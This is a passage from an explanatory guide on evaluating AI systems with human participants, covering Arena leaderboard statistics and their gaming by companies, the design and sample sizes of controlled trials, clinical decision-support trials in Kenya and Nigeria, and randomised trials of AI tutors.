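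The Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. It gives each AI model a strength and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B. A wins half the time if they are equal, and about 73% of the time if a is higher by 1. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them. The published score is the strength, rescaled. The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true if one model is better at poems and another at code.

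Arena's voters seem reasonably careful. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same answers, checking facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes each time. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. In health advice, those are the errors an evaluator most needs to catch, though they may not matter much for poems. The researchers also expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and their study covered helpfulness, not safety.

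Companies can also take advantage of how the leaderboard works. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on Arena.

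LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but an AI company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. With margins of about ±21 points, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high. LMArena calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. It also says any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, although Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory doing so.

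New votes correct for luck but not for tuning a model to Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an LLM judge, so the result can't show how much real votes would change. The result still suggests that a company with more Arena data can get better at Arena's kind of prompt, which helps a buyer only if the buyer's users write similar prompts.

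The rules have since changed somewhat. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets companies test several unreleased versions, but it marks a score from such tests as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Someone choosing a model should wait until its score is no longer preliminary, and should treat models whose margins of error overlap as roughly tied.

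Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. The researchers identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's win rate within a pair showed no trend.

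A company that surveys its customers every month could therefore see satisfaction fall even if its chatbot is as good as before. It can correct for this by including an unchanged model in every survey and subtracting the change in that model's ratings. When Chen and colleagues corrected each model's trend with votes on other unchanged models, the average drift fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

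### Rating a conversation

An Arena vote usually follows a very short conversation, 1.3 turns on average in the early data. In other designs, people work with a system until they finish a task or give up, and then answer questions about the experience.

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) presents HALIE, a framework for evaluating how people and language models work together. It classifies a measure by whether it concerns the final result or the whole process, whether the user or an outsider makes the judgement, and whether it records quality or preference. An ordinary benchmark covers only one of the eight possible combinations, an outsider's judgement of the quality of the final result.

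The HALIE researchers collected 1,015 interactions on five tasks with four language models of the time. In the crossword task, people rated one OpenAI model, TextDavinci, significantly more helpful than the others. Yet they got significantly more letters right with it in only one of the five puzzles, and in another they did worse. The researchers suspect that people mistook its fluent, confident errors for help. A helpfulness rating is therefore weak evidence that a system helped, which the researchers could see only because they also marked the crosswords.

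They also found that the model that scored worst on a quiz's nutrition questions by itself tied for the best score when people used it. The quiz had only six nutrition questions, so this result alone proves little, but it is consistent with the much larger differences between model-alone and users' scores in ChatBench.

CheckMate, a website for the same kind of study, asks people to rate every reply. Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, used it with participants ranging from undergraduates to professors of mathematics. Each tried to prove theorems with the help of three unlabelled models, then rated the replies for correctness and helpfulness. The two ratings usually agreed, but a single rating for quality would have hidden the cases where they differed. One participant gave GPT-4 a low mark for correctness and a fairly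 high one for helpfulness, because its reply was full of errors but included the outline of a proof and the theorem needed for it. Other replies were completely correct but too long to be much use.

CheckMate's participants were in an awkward position to judge the AI's responses. Participants who couldn't prove the theorem might not notice a false step, while those who could were asked to imagine what help they would want if they couldn't. Collins and colleagues suggest giving the problems to students who have not solved them, who would judge helpfulness, and sending the transcripts to outside experts, who would judge correctness. The sample was also small, with 25 entries and 261 rated exchanges.

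### Comparing people with and without the system

Only a controlled comparison shows whether people do better because of the system. The ten-scenario medical trial and ChatBench both used this design. Votes or ratings could not have shown the medical trial's main result, that chatbot users chose no better than people with a search engine.

Researchers use the same design to study harmful uplift, which is how much a system adds to people's ability to cause harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the AI alone, and people with the AI. They summarise the results in two ratios:

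U = people with AI / people without AI

S = people with AI / the better of people alone and AI alone

U measures uplift and S measures synergy. If people score 40% alone, the model scores 90% alone, and people with the model score 60%, then U is 1.5 and S is 0.67. The model helps people here, but they would score higher by letting it do the whole task.

A ratio can mislead when few people succeed without help. In the experiment that gave beginners computer-based biology questions, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. That is an uplift of about 3.4, but the gain is about 12 points, compared with 20 in the example above. If no one succeeds without help, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system enables something new. But a result of 0 out of 20 people is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, so a report should always give both rates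 along with the ratio.

The main weakness of harmful-uplift studies is that researchers can't ethically have people attempt the dangerous task, so they use a harmless one that needs similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show first that results on this task predict results on other safe tasks well enough to explain more than a quarter of the variation. That is a low threshold, and no one can safely test whether results on harmless tasks predict results on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues also judge that most existing uplift studies, including those by AI companies, have samples that are too small or no proper control group.

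Some researchers would make the performance of people working with AI the standard measure of progress. Benchmarks usually compare AI alone with people alone and count a task as solved once the AI does better, which encourages developers to build replacements for people. A team benchmark would instead rank systems by how well people do with them. It could also record whether people accept good suggestions and reject bad ones, and what they can do afterwards without help. For example, a benchmark could compare four ways of fixing the same set of real software bugs: programmers alone, the AI alone, programmers working alongside the AI, and programmers correcting fixes the AI has already made.

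A system that asks good questions would be more likely to do well on such a benchmark. But experienced users will get more out of the same model, so a developer could climb the ranking by recruiting them. Whoever runs the benchmark would therefore have to randomly assign people from one pool to the systems and measure their skill with AI. For software that works without a user, the model-alone score is still more relevant.

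### Running a controlled comparison

Suppose the health service wants to know whether its chatbot helps people choose where to go with a new symptom.

The service first has to decide who the claim is about. If the chatbot is for every adult in the region, the sample needs to include older people, poor readers, people writing in a second language and people who have never used a chatbot. A trial advertised only in its app would leave out many of them.

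The comparison group should have access to whatever people would otherwise use. For most people that means a search engine, a health website or a relative, and for some it means another chatbot.

Doctors need to agree on the right answer to each scenario beforehand, and the scenarios have to include minor complaints as well as emergencies. If every scenario called for hospital, a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would get full marks. The website should stop people from pasting in the scenario, as ChatBench did, so that they describe the problem in their own words.

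Participants in a pretend scenario have little reason to try hard. A small bonus for each correct choice, as in ChatBench, helps, but a large one would also reward cheating. Both groups should get the same bonus terms.

A computer should then assign people to the groups at random. Some studies have each person work both with and without the system, which cancels out differences between people. In the HALIE quiz, for example, everyone answered half the questions with a model and half without. But people learn during a study, and HALIE's users changed how they phrased their prompts over the course of the quiz. CheckMate reduced such effects by giving each person a different problem for each model and shuffling the order of the models. Separate groups are simpler and safer for the health service.

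The analysis should keep everyone assigned to the chatbot in that group, even if they don't use the chatbot. HALIE's participants used the model for 86% of the questions where they could. Leaving out those who don't use it would undo the random assignment, because the analysis would then compare the people keenest to use the chatbot with everyone in the other group.

Before collecting any data, the service should choose one main outcome, here the share of people who pick the right course of action, and publicly register it with the planned analysis. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 64%. The service can still report other measures, such as time and satisfaction, as secondary results. For harmful uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to publish results with and without a correction for multiple tests,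 because a strict correction can hide a real danger.

The next step is a pilot, which Lee and colleagues recommend whenever it is unclear how people will use a system. Twenty people may be enough to show that the instructions are confusing or that nearly everyone gets the scenarios right without help, but they are far too few to estimate the chatbot's benefit. If the pilot leads to changes, its data should stay out of the main result.

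After the main trial, the transcripts can show where things went wrong. The CheckMate researchers read every message, drew up ten categories, such as asking for a definition or correcting the model, and sorted the messages into them. More than 90% of opening messages fell into four categories, and corrections came later. The health service could ask four questions of each transcript. Did the person say, or the chatbot ask, whether the pain came on suddenly? Did the chatbot advise hospital? Was the advice near the top of the reply? Did the person then choose hospital? The first "no" is usually the best place to start improving the system. Only one person coded each message in CheckMate, but it is better to have two people code a sample independently, without knowing what the participant finally chose, and to report how often they agree.

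The service must plan for consent and participant protection from the start, and an ethics committee should review the plan before anyone takes part. Participants need to know that they are talking to an AI, what the researchers will record and that they can stop at any time. Those who work through a scenario may leave believing bad advice, so the researchers should give everyone the right answer at the end. If people bring real symptoms, a clinician has to watch for emergencies and be able to step in. Researchers can protect privacy and still tell participants apart by giving each one a random code. CheckMate stored no identifiers, so its researchers can't say whether the 25 entries came from 25 people.

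### Letting people answer first

Researchers sometimes ask people to answer a question on their own before they use the chatbot, then compare their answers from before and after. In ChatBench, this comparison showed that GPT-4o's help with high school mathematics often corrected wrong answers and seldom made right answers wrong. A study that collects only final answers can't measure these two effects separately.

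But answering first also changes how people use the chatbot. Someone who has already worked on a problem may ask a better question or notice a mistake in the reply, but may also be reluctant to abandon their written answer. In ChatBench, GPT-4o's users outperformed Llama's by a smaller margin when people tried the question first. So the answer-first version measures how much a chatbot helps people who have already thought about the problem, which someone with a terrible headache probably hasn't.

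Part of any improvement may also come from answering a second time. The comparison group should answer twice too, with a search engine or other ordinary help the second time, so that researchers can separate this effect from the chatbot's. A trial meant to predict normal use should let people start however they like and, if there is enough money, add an answer-first group to study how people change their minds.

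### How many people a trial needs

Suppose about 44% of people choose the right course of action without the chatbot, roughly as in the medical trial, and the service would adopt the chatbot if it raised this to 54%. The service accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of independent answers needed in each group is:

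n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The first term is about 7.85 when calculated before rounding to 1.96 and 0.84, so n is 7.85 × (0.2464 + 0.2484) / 0.01, or about 388.

If each person does two scenarios, their answers aren't independent, because someone who gets one right is more likely to get the other right. To allow for this, the service multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. With two answers and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.1. Each group then needs about 427 answers from 214 people, so the trial needs 428 people in total. If the service expects one in ten people to drop out, it should recruit about 238 per group.

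Other plans need very different numbers, again with two answers per person and a correlation of 0.1.

| Plan | Answers per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 44% to 54% with 80% power | 427 | 214 |
| The same rise with 95% power | 707 | 354 |
| A rise from 44% to 49% with 80% power | 1,714 | 857 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power for studies of harmful uplift, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Halving the effect a study must detect roughly quadruples the sample it needs, so human trials are a poor way to compare two chatbot versions that differ only slightly. The medical trial had 600 answers per group, and on the same assumptions it could reliably have detected a difference of eight or nine points.

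The formula doesn't show whether the results apply to other scenarios, and adding participants can't fix this. With only ten scenarios, a trial of thousands of people would measure the chatbot's effect on those ten very precisely but leave its effect on other conditions unclear. When the budget allows a choice, writing more scenarios is often better than collecting more answers to each.

A trial that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that the two groups are equal. If both ended at 44%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points either way, so the chatbot might still be making people noticeably worse at choosing. To support a claim that a system does no harm, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which evaluators decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole plausible range of differences lies within that limit.

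### Problems with human evidence

A well-planned trial can still give a wrong answer if the participants behave differently from real users. They might do so, for example, because they are role-playing, as in the ten-scenario trial. The best remedy is to recruit people who already have the need, as the SymptomAI study did. If that is too dangerous, researchers can compare role-players with real patients on a harmless complaint such as a cold. A large difference would be a reason to distrust results from emergency scenarios too.

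Online participants are also rarely typical of the people a service is for. HALIE's quiz used 342 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Such workers are used to following written instructions on a screen. A health service can also recruit through clinics and by telephone, and set a minimum number for each group it cares about. Adjusting the results for age helps if the sample has too few older people, but not if the only older people are confident computer users. A separate conclusion about people over 70 would need about 214 of them in each arm, so most trials can draw firm conclusions about only one or two groups.

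Participants may secretly use AI. This does the most damage in the comparison group, because it makes the groups more alike. Suppose a fifth of the people who are supposed to work without a chatbot use one as good as the one being tested. Their group's success rate rises from 44% to 46%, the difference between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 8, and the trial would need 336 people per group instead of 214. HALIE told people not to use search engines and warned them when they switched tabs, but these measures can't detect someone using a second device.

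If people would normally be free to use a chatbot, the simplest remedy is to allow it and record it, because a realistic comparison would include that use. If the trial has to forbid it, researchers can have some participants work in a supervised room. A large difference between their results and those of people at home would suggest cheating. Researchers can also ask participants at the end whether they used AI, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay. They shouldn't just remove suspected cheats, because cheating is easier to spot in one group than in the other, and removing people unevenly would bias the comparison.

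Human ratings have limitations too. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies and found that the most frequently reported limitation was the raters' subjectivity. Panels generally had five or fewer raters. Five studies didn't define what they were rating, and those that did used the same word for different things, so "usefulness" could mean relevance in one study and clarity in another. Some studies had clinicians rate how easy a text would be for patients to understand.

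Written definitions with an example for each score, and a practice round before the real one, remove some of the disagreement. Averaging over more raters removes more. If the marks of any two raters have a correlation of r, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.4, two raters give a reliability of 0.57, five give 0.77 and ten give 0.87. A study with only two raters and an r that low shouldn't draw conclusions from small differences. Adding raters doesn't correct a mistake they all share, such as overlooking the same missing warning, and it doesn't make up for asking the wrong people.

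*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the choice of raters can matter. In the study, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 30 medical questions that people had posted on Reddit. Five physicians and ten members of the public then rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The physicians saw clear differences, rating ChatGPT the most accurate and complete, the best at conveying urgency and the least likely to cause harm. The lay raters liked all three models about equally. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians considered more complete and accurate were harder for lay raters to understand.

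The evidence is weaker than it first appears. The lay raters were about 25 years old on average, and the physicians agreed with each other only moderately. The researchers also limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which may have lowered its marks for completeness. The physicians rated accuracy and potential harm, while the public rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice, so the study doesn't show whether lay people can recognise a more accurate answer when asked to look for one. It does show that a company could get excellent trust ratings from the public without learning which of its models physicians consider safest.

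Each group should therefore rate what it can judge. Clinicians can mark whether the advice is correct and urgent enough, and members of the public can report whether it was clear. Even for clarity, asking readers of the headache advice what they would do next, and how soon, is better than asking them to rate it out of five.

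## Measuring results instead of opinions

Someone who reads the headache advice and says they would go to hospital may still stay at home, and someone who goes may turn out to have a migraine. An evaluation can measure five things along the way. The later ones are closer to what matters but usually harder to measure.

| Measure | For the headache | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the output | Whether the reply recommends hospital | The person may not read it or act on it |
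| User satisfaction | How the person rates the chatbot | People can like bad advice |
| Expert opinion of the work | How a doctor rates the written record | The doctor sees only what someone wrote down |
| The decision taken | Whether the person goes to hospital | Hospital may have been the wrong choice |
| What happened to the person | Whether they recovered | Recovery may have had other causes |

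In health research, process measures record how well people did the work, such as the quality of a clinical note, and outcome measures record what happened to patients, such as whether they recovered. Adding people to an evaluation doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. For example, a trial that asks thousands of patients only whether they liked the service measures satisfaction. Anyone who stops at an early measure relies on an outcome assumption, that doing well on the measure leads to the result that matters. Two studies of one tool in Kenya tested that assumption.

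### Fewer errors on paper

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training instead of a doctor. Its tool, AI Consult, works inside the electronic medical record, where GPT-4o checks entries as the clinical officer makes them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge, but the clinician still makes every decision.

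*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where a random half of the clinicians in each clinic had a tool called AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% with it.

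The reviewers often disagreed about whether a record contained an error (kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29), but because they were blinded, this probably added noise without favouring either group. The length of the notes is a bigger worry, because a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with AI and 490 without. When language models marked the records, the measured benefit was even larger, with 19% to 22% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because AI Consult, itself a language model that checks notes, taught clinicians to write notes that language models rate highly. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

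Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered, so the result is weak. But if about half of visits involved a treatment error and only about 4% of patients weren't feeling better eight days later, most of these errors probably had no effect that patients noticed by then.

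Information from patients can mislead too. Of the patients who received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think these patients were satisfied because they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that counted visits to other providers as failures could make its results look better by handing out unnecessary antibiotics.

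### The same tool in a randomised trial

In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a larger test of the outcome assumption. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients whom those officers treated.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. A treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had the tool.

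Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this means roughly 23% fewer failures with AI, plausibly between 45% fewer and 8% more.

The physicians also reviewed 2,000 records and again preferred those written with AI. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. But the specific decisions the researchers checked did not clearly improve. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, for example, clinicians handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with AI and 46% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

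Patients may have missed some of the possible benefit because clinicians often did not fully follow AI Consult's advice. The panel examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had given a red warning and rated 92% of its advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%.

The choice of measure also affects how people hear about a trial. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is based on the physicians' favourable opinion. The finding that patient outcomes did not differ significantly appears in the line below. Both statements are accurate, but someone who read only the headline might expect healthier patients.

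### Why the raw and adjusted figures differ

The raw figures slightly favour care without AI (odds ratio about 1.08), but the adjusted figure favours AI. This can happen when the two groups have different mixes of clinics. In the invented example below, AI reduces failures at both clinics but seems to increase them overall.

| | Clinic with few failures | Clinic with many failures | Both clinics |
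|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 48 of 1,600 (3%) | 50 of 2,000 (2.5%) |
| Without AI | 16 of 1,600 (1%) | 16 of 400 (4%) | 32 of 2,000 (1.6%) |

The group with AI looks worse because most of its patients came from the clinic where failures were common.

The mix of clinics also differed greatly between the two groups in the Penda trial. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 8.6% of those in the other group. The Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% of the AI group and 13% of the other. The adjusted figure comes from a model that gives each clinic its own underlying failure rate, so it mostly compares clinicians who work in the same place. The model also accounts for differences between clinicians, which keeps one clinician with many failures from dominating the result.

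The uneven mix is a likely but unproven explanation, because the paper gives no failure rates for individual clinics. The estimated effect favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. However, the model that produced those estimates pulls each clinic's result towards the average, which weakens this support.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect, because the raw figure also includes the effect of going to a particular clinic. Researchers can reduce this problem beforehand by assigning clinicians to the groups separately within each clinic, as Korom and colleagues did.

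### What the trial could have detected

The trial is weak evidence that AI Consult has no effect, because it could reliably detect only a very large one. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. With the sample-size formula for comparing two rates, at 80% power, that takes about 2,300 independent patients per arm:

7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

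Outcomes for patients who see the same clinician aren't independent, because some clinicians have more failures than others. The trial had about 91 patients per clinician. With an illustrative correlation of 0.01 between outcomes for the same clinician's patients, the required number of patients is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9 times as large, or about 4,400 per arm. The trial had just over 4,600 per arm, so it was barely large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate.

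Halving the failure rate was an ambitious target, because the earlier study had found only 13% fewer treatment errors. If failures fell by the same proportion, the rate would drop from 2% to 1.74%, and detecting a drop that small would require far more patients.

| Fall in treatment failure | Independent patients per arm | With 91 patients per clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
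| 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,500 |
| 2% to 1.74% | 42,600 | 81,000 |

The middle row is close to the trial's estimated effect. With the same assumed correlation, the trial had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of that size. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit, but a fall of a quarter is still quite possible and would matter a great deal across a health system.

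Running the same trial for longer would have helped little. With about 51 clinicians in each arm and a correlation of 0.01, even millions of patients would provide only as much information as 5,100 independent ones (51 / 0.01). The trial would have needed more clinicians as well as more patients.

Serious harm is even harder to study. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went into hospital. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. They call the tool safe in their abstract, but warn that the lack of a difference isn't evidence that care with AI is as safe as care without it.

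### When experts disagree about the same patients

Researchers can avoid waiting for rare outcomes by checking decisions against better information than the written record. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) did this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined the same patient and provided the treatment. The physician later rated both versions of the plan without being told which one the AI had influenced.

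The health workers said the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the on-site physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and AI feedback reduced that share by only about one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Reviewers can reach different conclusions about the same plans. Academic physicians reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients, whom they hadn't met. By their ratings, AI feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. By the on-site physicians' ratings, the reduction for the same 59 patients was 4 points, which could be due to chance. The academics judged the AI-assisted plan less harmful in about 38% of comparisons and the original less harmful in 13%, while the on-site physicians slightly preferred the originals. These percentages don't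 apply to all patients, because the researchers picked the 59 whose original plans the on-site physicians had rated as very harmful or whose plans they thought had changed a lot between versions.

It isn't obvious which group was right. They disagreed mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI often recommended more care. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, but the on-site physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up the treatment. Physicians reviewing records afterward also can't notice a symptom that the health worker never recorded, and the reviews of Penda's records have the same limitation.

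Laboratory tests provided a more objective measure for three conditions. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had planned to test them. AI feedback led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more needless tests for the other two conditions. One of the 27 extra anaemia tests was positive. The feedback didn't significantly reduce the number of cases health workers missed or improve the match between patients' conditions and the planned treatments.

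These tests couldn't show whether better care for high blood pressure would have prevented strokes years later. The study also took place in the dry season, when malaria was rare. The on-site physicians treated everyone, so the study can't show how patients would have fared under either version of the plan. Still, a developer who had asked only the health workers and the academics would have concluded that the tool clearly worked.

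### Doing well with help and learning

In education, it is easiest to measure how well students do while the AI is helping them, but a tutor's purpose is to improve what they can do later without it. One can improve while the other gets worse. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version that gave tutor-like hints avoided this harm.

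In a related experiment, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tutor with more than 6,000 middle-school students during maths practice. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, the tutor made students more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain. A benchmark that scored the tutor only on the next question would have missed the result from a week later.

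Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 measured results over longer periods. Their effects are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much students' scores vary.

The largest gain came from a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms, described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). For eight weeks, teachers in half the classrooms planned lessons in which pairs of students worked with Google's Gemini. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside company to write and administer the tests. Teachers in both groups also received the same training. Students who were already good at maths gained most, so the gap between them and weaker students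 widened, which the average doesn't show.

In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools for two years. Students who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year compared with students who had the usual extra lessons. That is about what other research predicts for Khan Academy without an AI tutor, possibly because students seldom used Khanmigo. The typical student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The whole package helped a little, but the trial can't show how much Khanmigo would help students who used it often.

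The third trial, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, found harm. It included 2,379 students and 30 instructors at a large US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. Students' activity on the university's learning website fell by 0.90 SD. Lower grades may partly reflect less participation if some instructors gave marks for taking part. A final grade is therefore a less direct measure of learning than an exam without AI.

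| Trial | How students used the AI | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In pairs, in lessons planned by teachers | Independently written maths test | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Optional help during required practice | School district's maths test | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| US university | Optional help within a course | Final grade | −0.37 SD |

These results come from studies that differed in the students' ages, the teachers' role and the measures, so they don't show that AI tutors work in Africa and fail in America. The university result isn't typical of universities either, since *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD, measured mainly with supervised pen-and-paper exams, from AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes. Differences between research teams can't fully explain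 the contrast. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) reports on two studies by one researcher that found hints of a benefit for struggling middle-school students and lower grades for college students. A school should therefore look for a trial with similar students, similar teaching and a test taken without AI. The model's score on a maths benchmark wouldn't have predicted how seldom Tennessee students would ask Khanmigo for help.

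### Choosing a measure when the outcome is rare or slow

The health service can start by writing down the result it cares about and estimating how often it happens. For the headache chatbot, the most important result is that people with bleeding around the brain get treatment in time. Such bleeding is so rare among people with headaches that no affordable trial could measure this result directly.

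The nearest useful measure is probably whether people decide correctly about going to hospital, as judged by a medical examination. The service could record who goes to hospital and have doctors examine a random sample of those who stay at home, with a quick route to hospital for anyone in danger. It would then count the people who needed care but didn't seek it and those who went unnecessarily. Like the laboratory tests in Kano, this method doesn't rely on what the person typed, and it needs far fewer people than a trial that measures deaths or disability.

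For results that are only moderately rare, the service can study people at higher risk. If treatment failed for 10% of patients instead of 2%, detecting a drop by half would take about 430 independent patients per arm instead of 2,300. The result would apply only to high-risk patients, who are often the ones who matter most.

Another option is to combine several bad results into one measure, as the Penda trial did. It recorded 196 treatment failures but only 31 deaths or hospital admissions, so the combined measure provided many more events to analyse. But a return visit for a persistent cough then counts the same as a death. Researchers should also report each part separately, in case a fall in minor problems hides a rise in serious ones.

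Routine records can make a very large study affordable. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so its records of return visits could provide far more data than phone calls. But those records don't show who went to another clinic or died at home. The service would also have to include many clinicians, because adding only patients wouldn't be enough, just as it wouldn't have been in the Penda trial.

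When a result takes years to appear, researchers may have to measure a stand-in that is available sooner. At least one study should measure both and show that systems which improve the stand-in also improve the later result. A correlation across people doesn't show this. Students who do well in practice tend to do well in exams, but in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, GPT-4 raised practice scores and lowered exam scores. A delayed test without AI is a much safer stand-in for lasting learning, provided the comparison group still hasn't had the tool by then.

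Researchers who measure results can also benefit from collecting expert opinions, which take less work to gather. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor and compared how much they learned for the GRE, a US graduate-school entrance exam. In a separate study, 51 expert tutors compared AI-written lesson plans. With both kinds of data, researchers can check whether students learn most from the tutors whose plans experts prefer. If they do, expert opinion could help choose between similar tutors later without a new trial each time.

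If the result for the main outcome is inconclusive, the service should claim only what the study showed. Penda can say that its clinicians wrote better records with AI Consult, but not yet that more of their patients got better.

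## Testing for effects over time and on institutions

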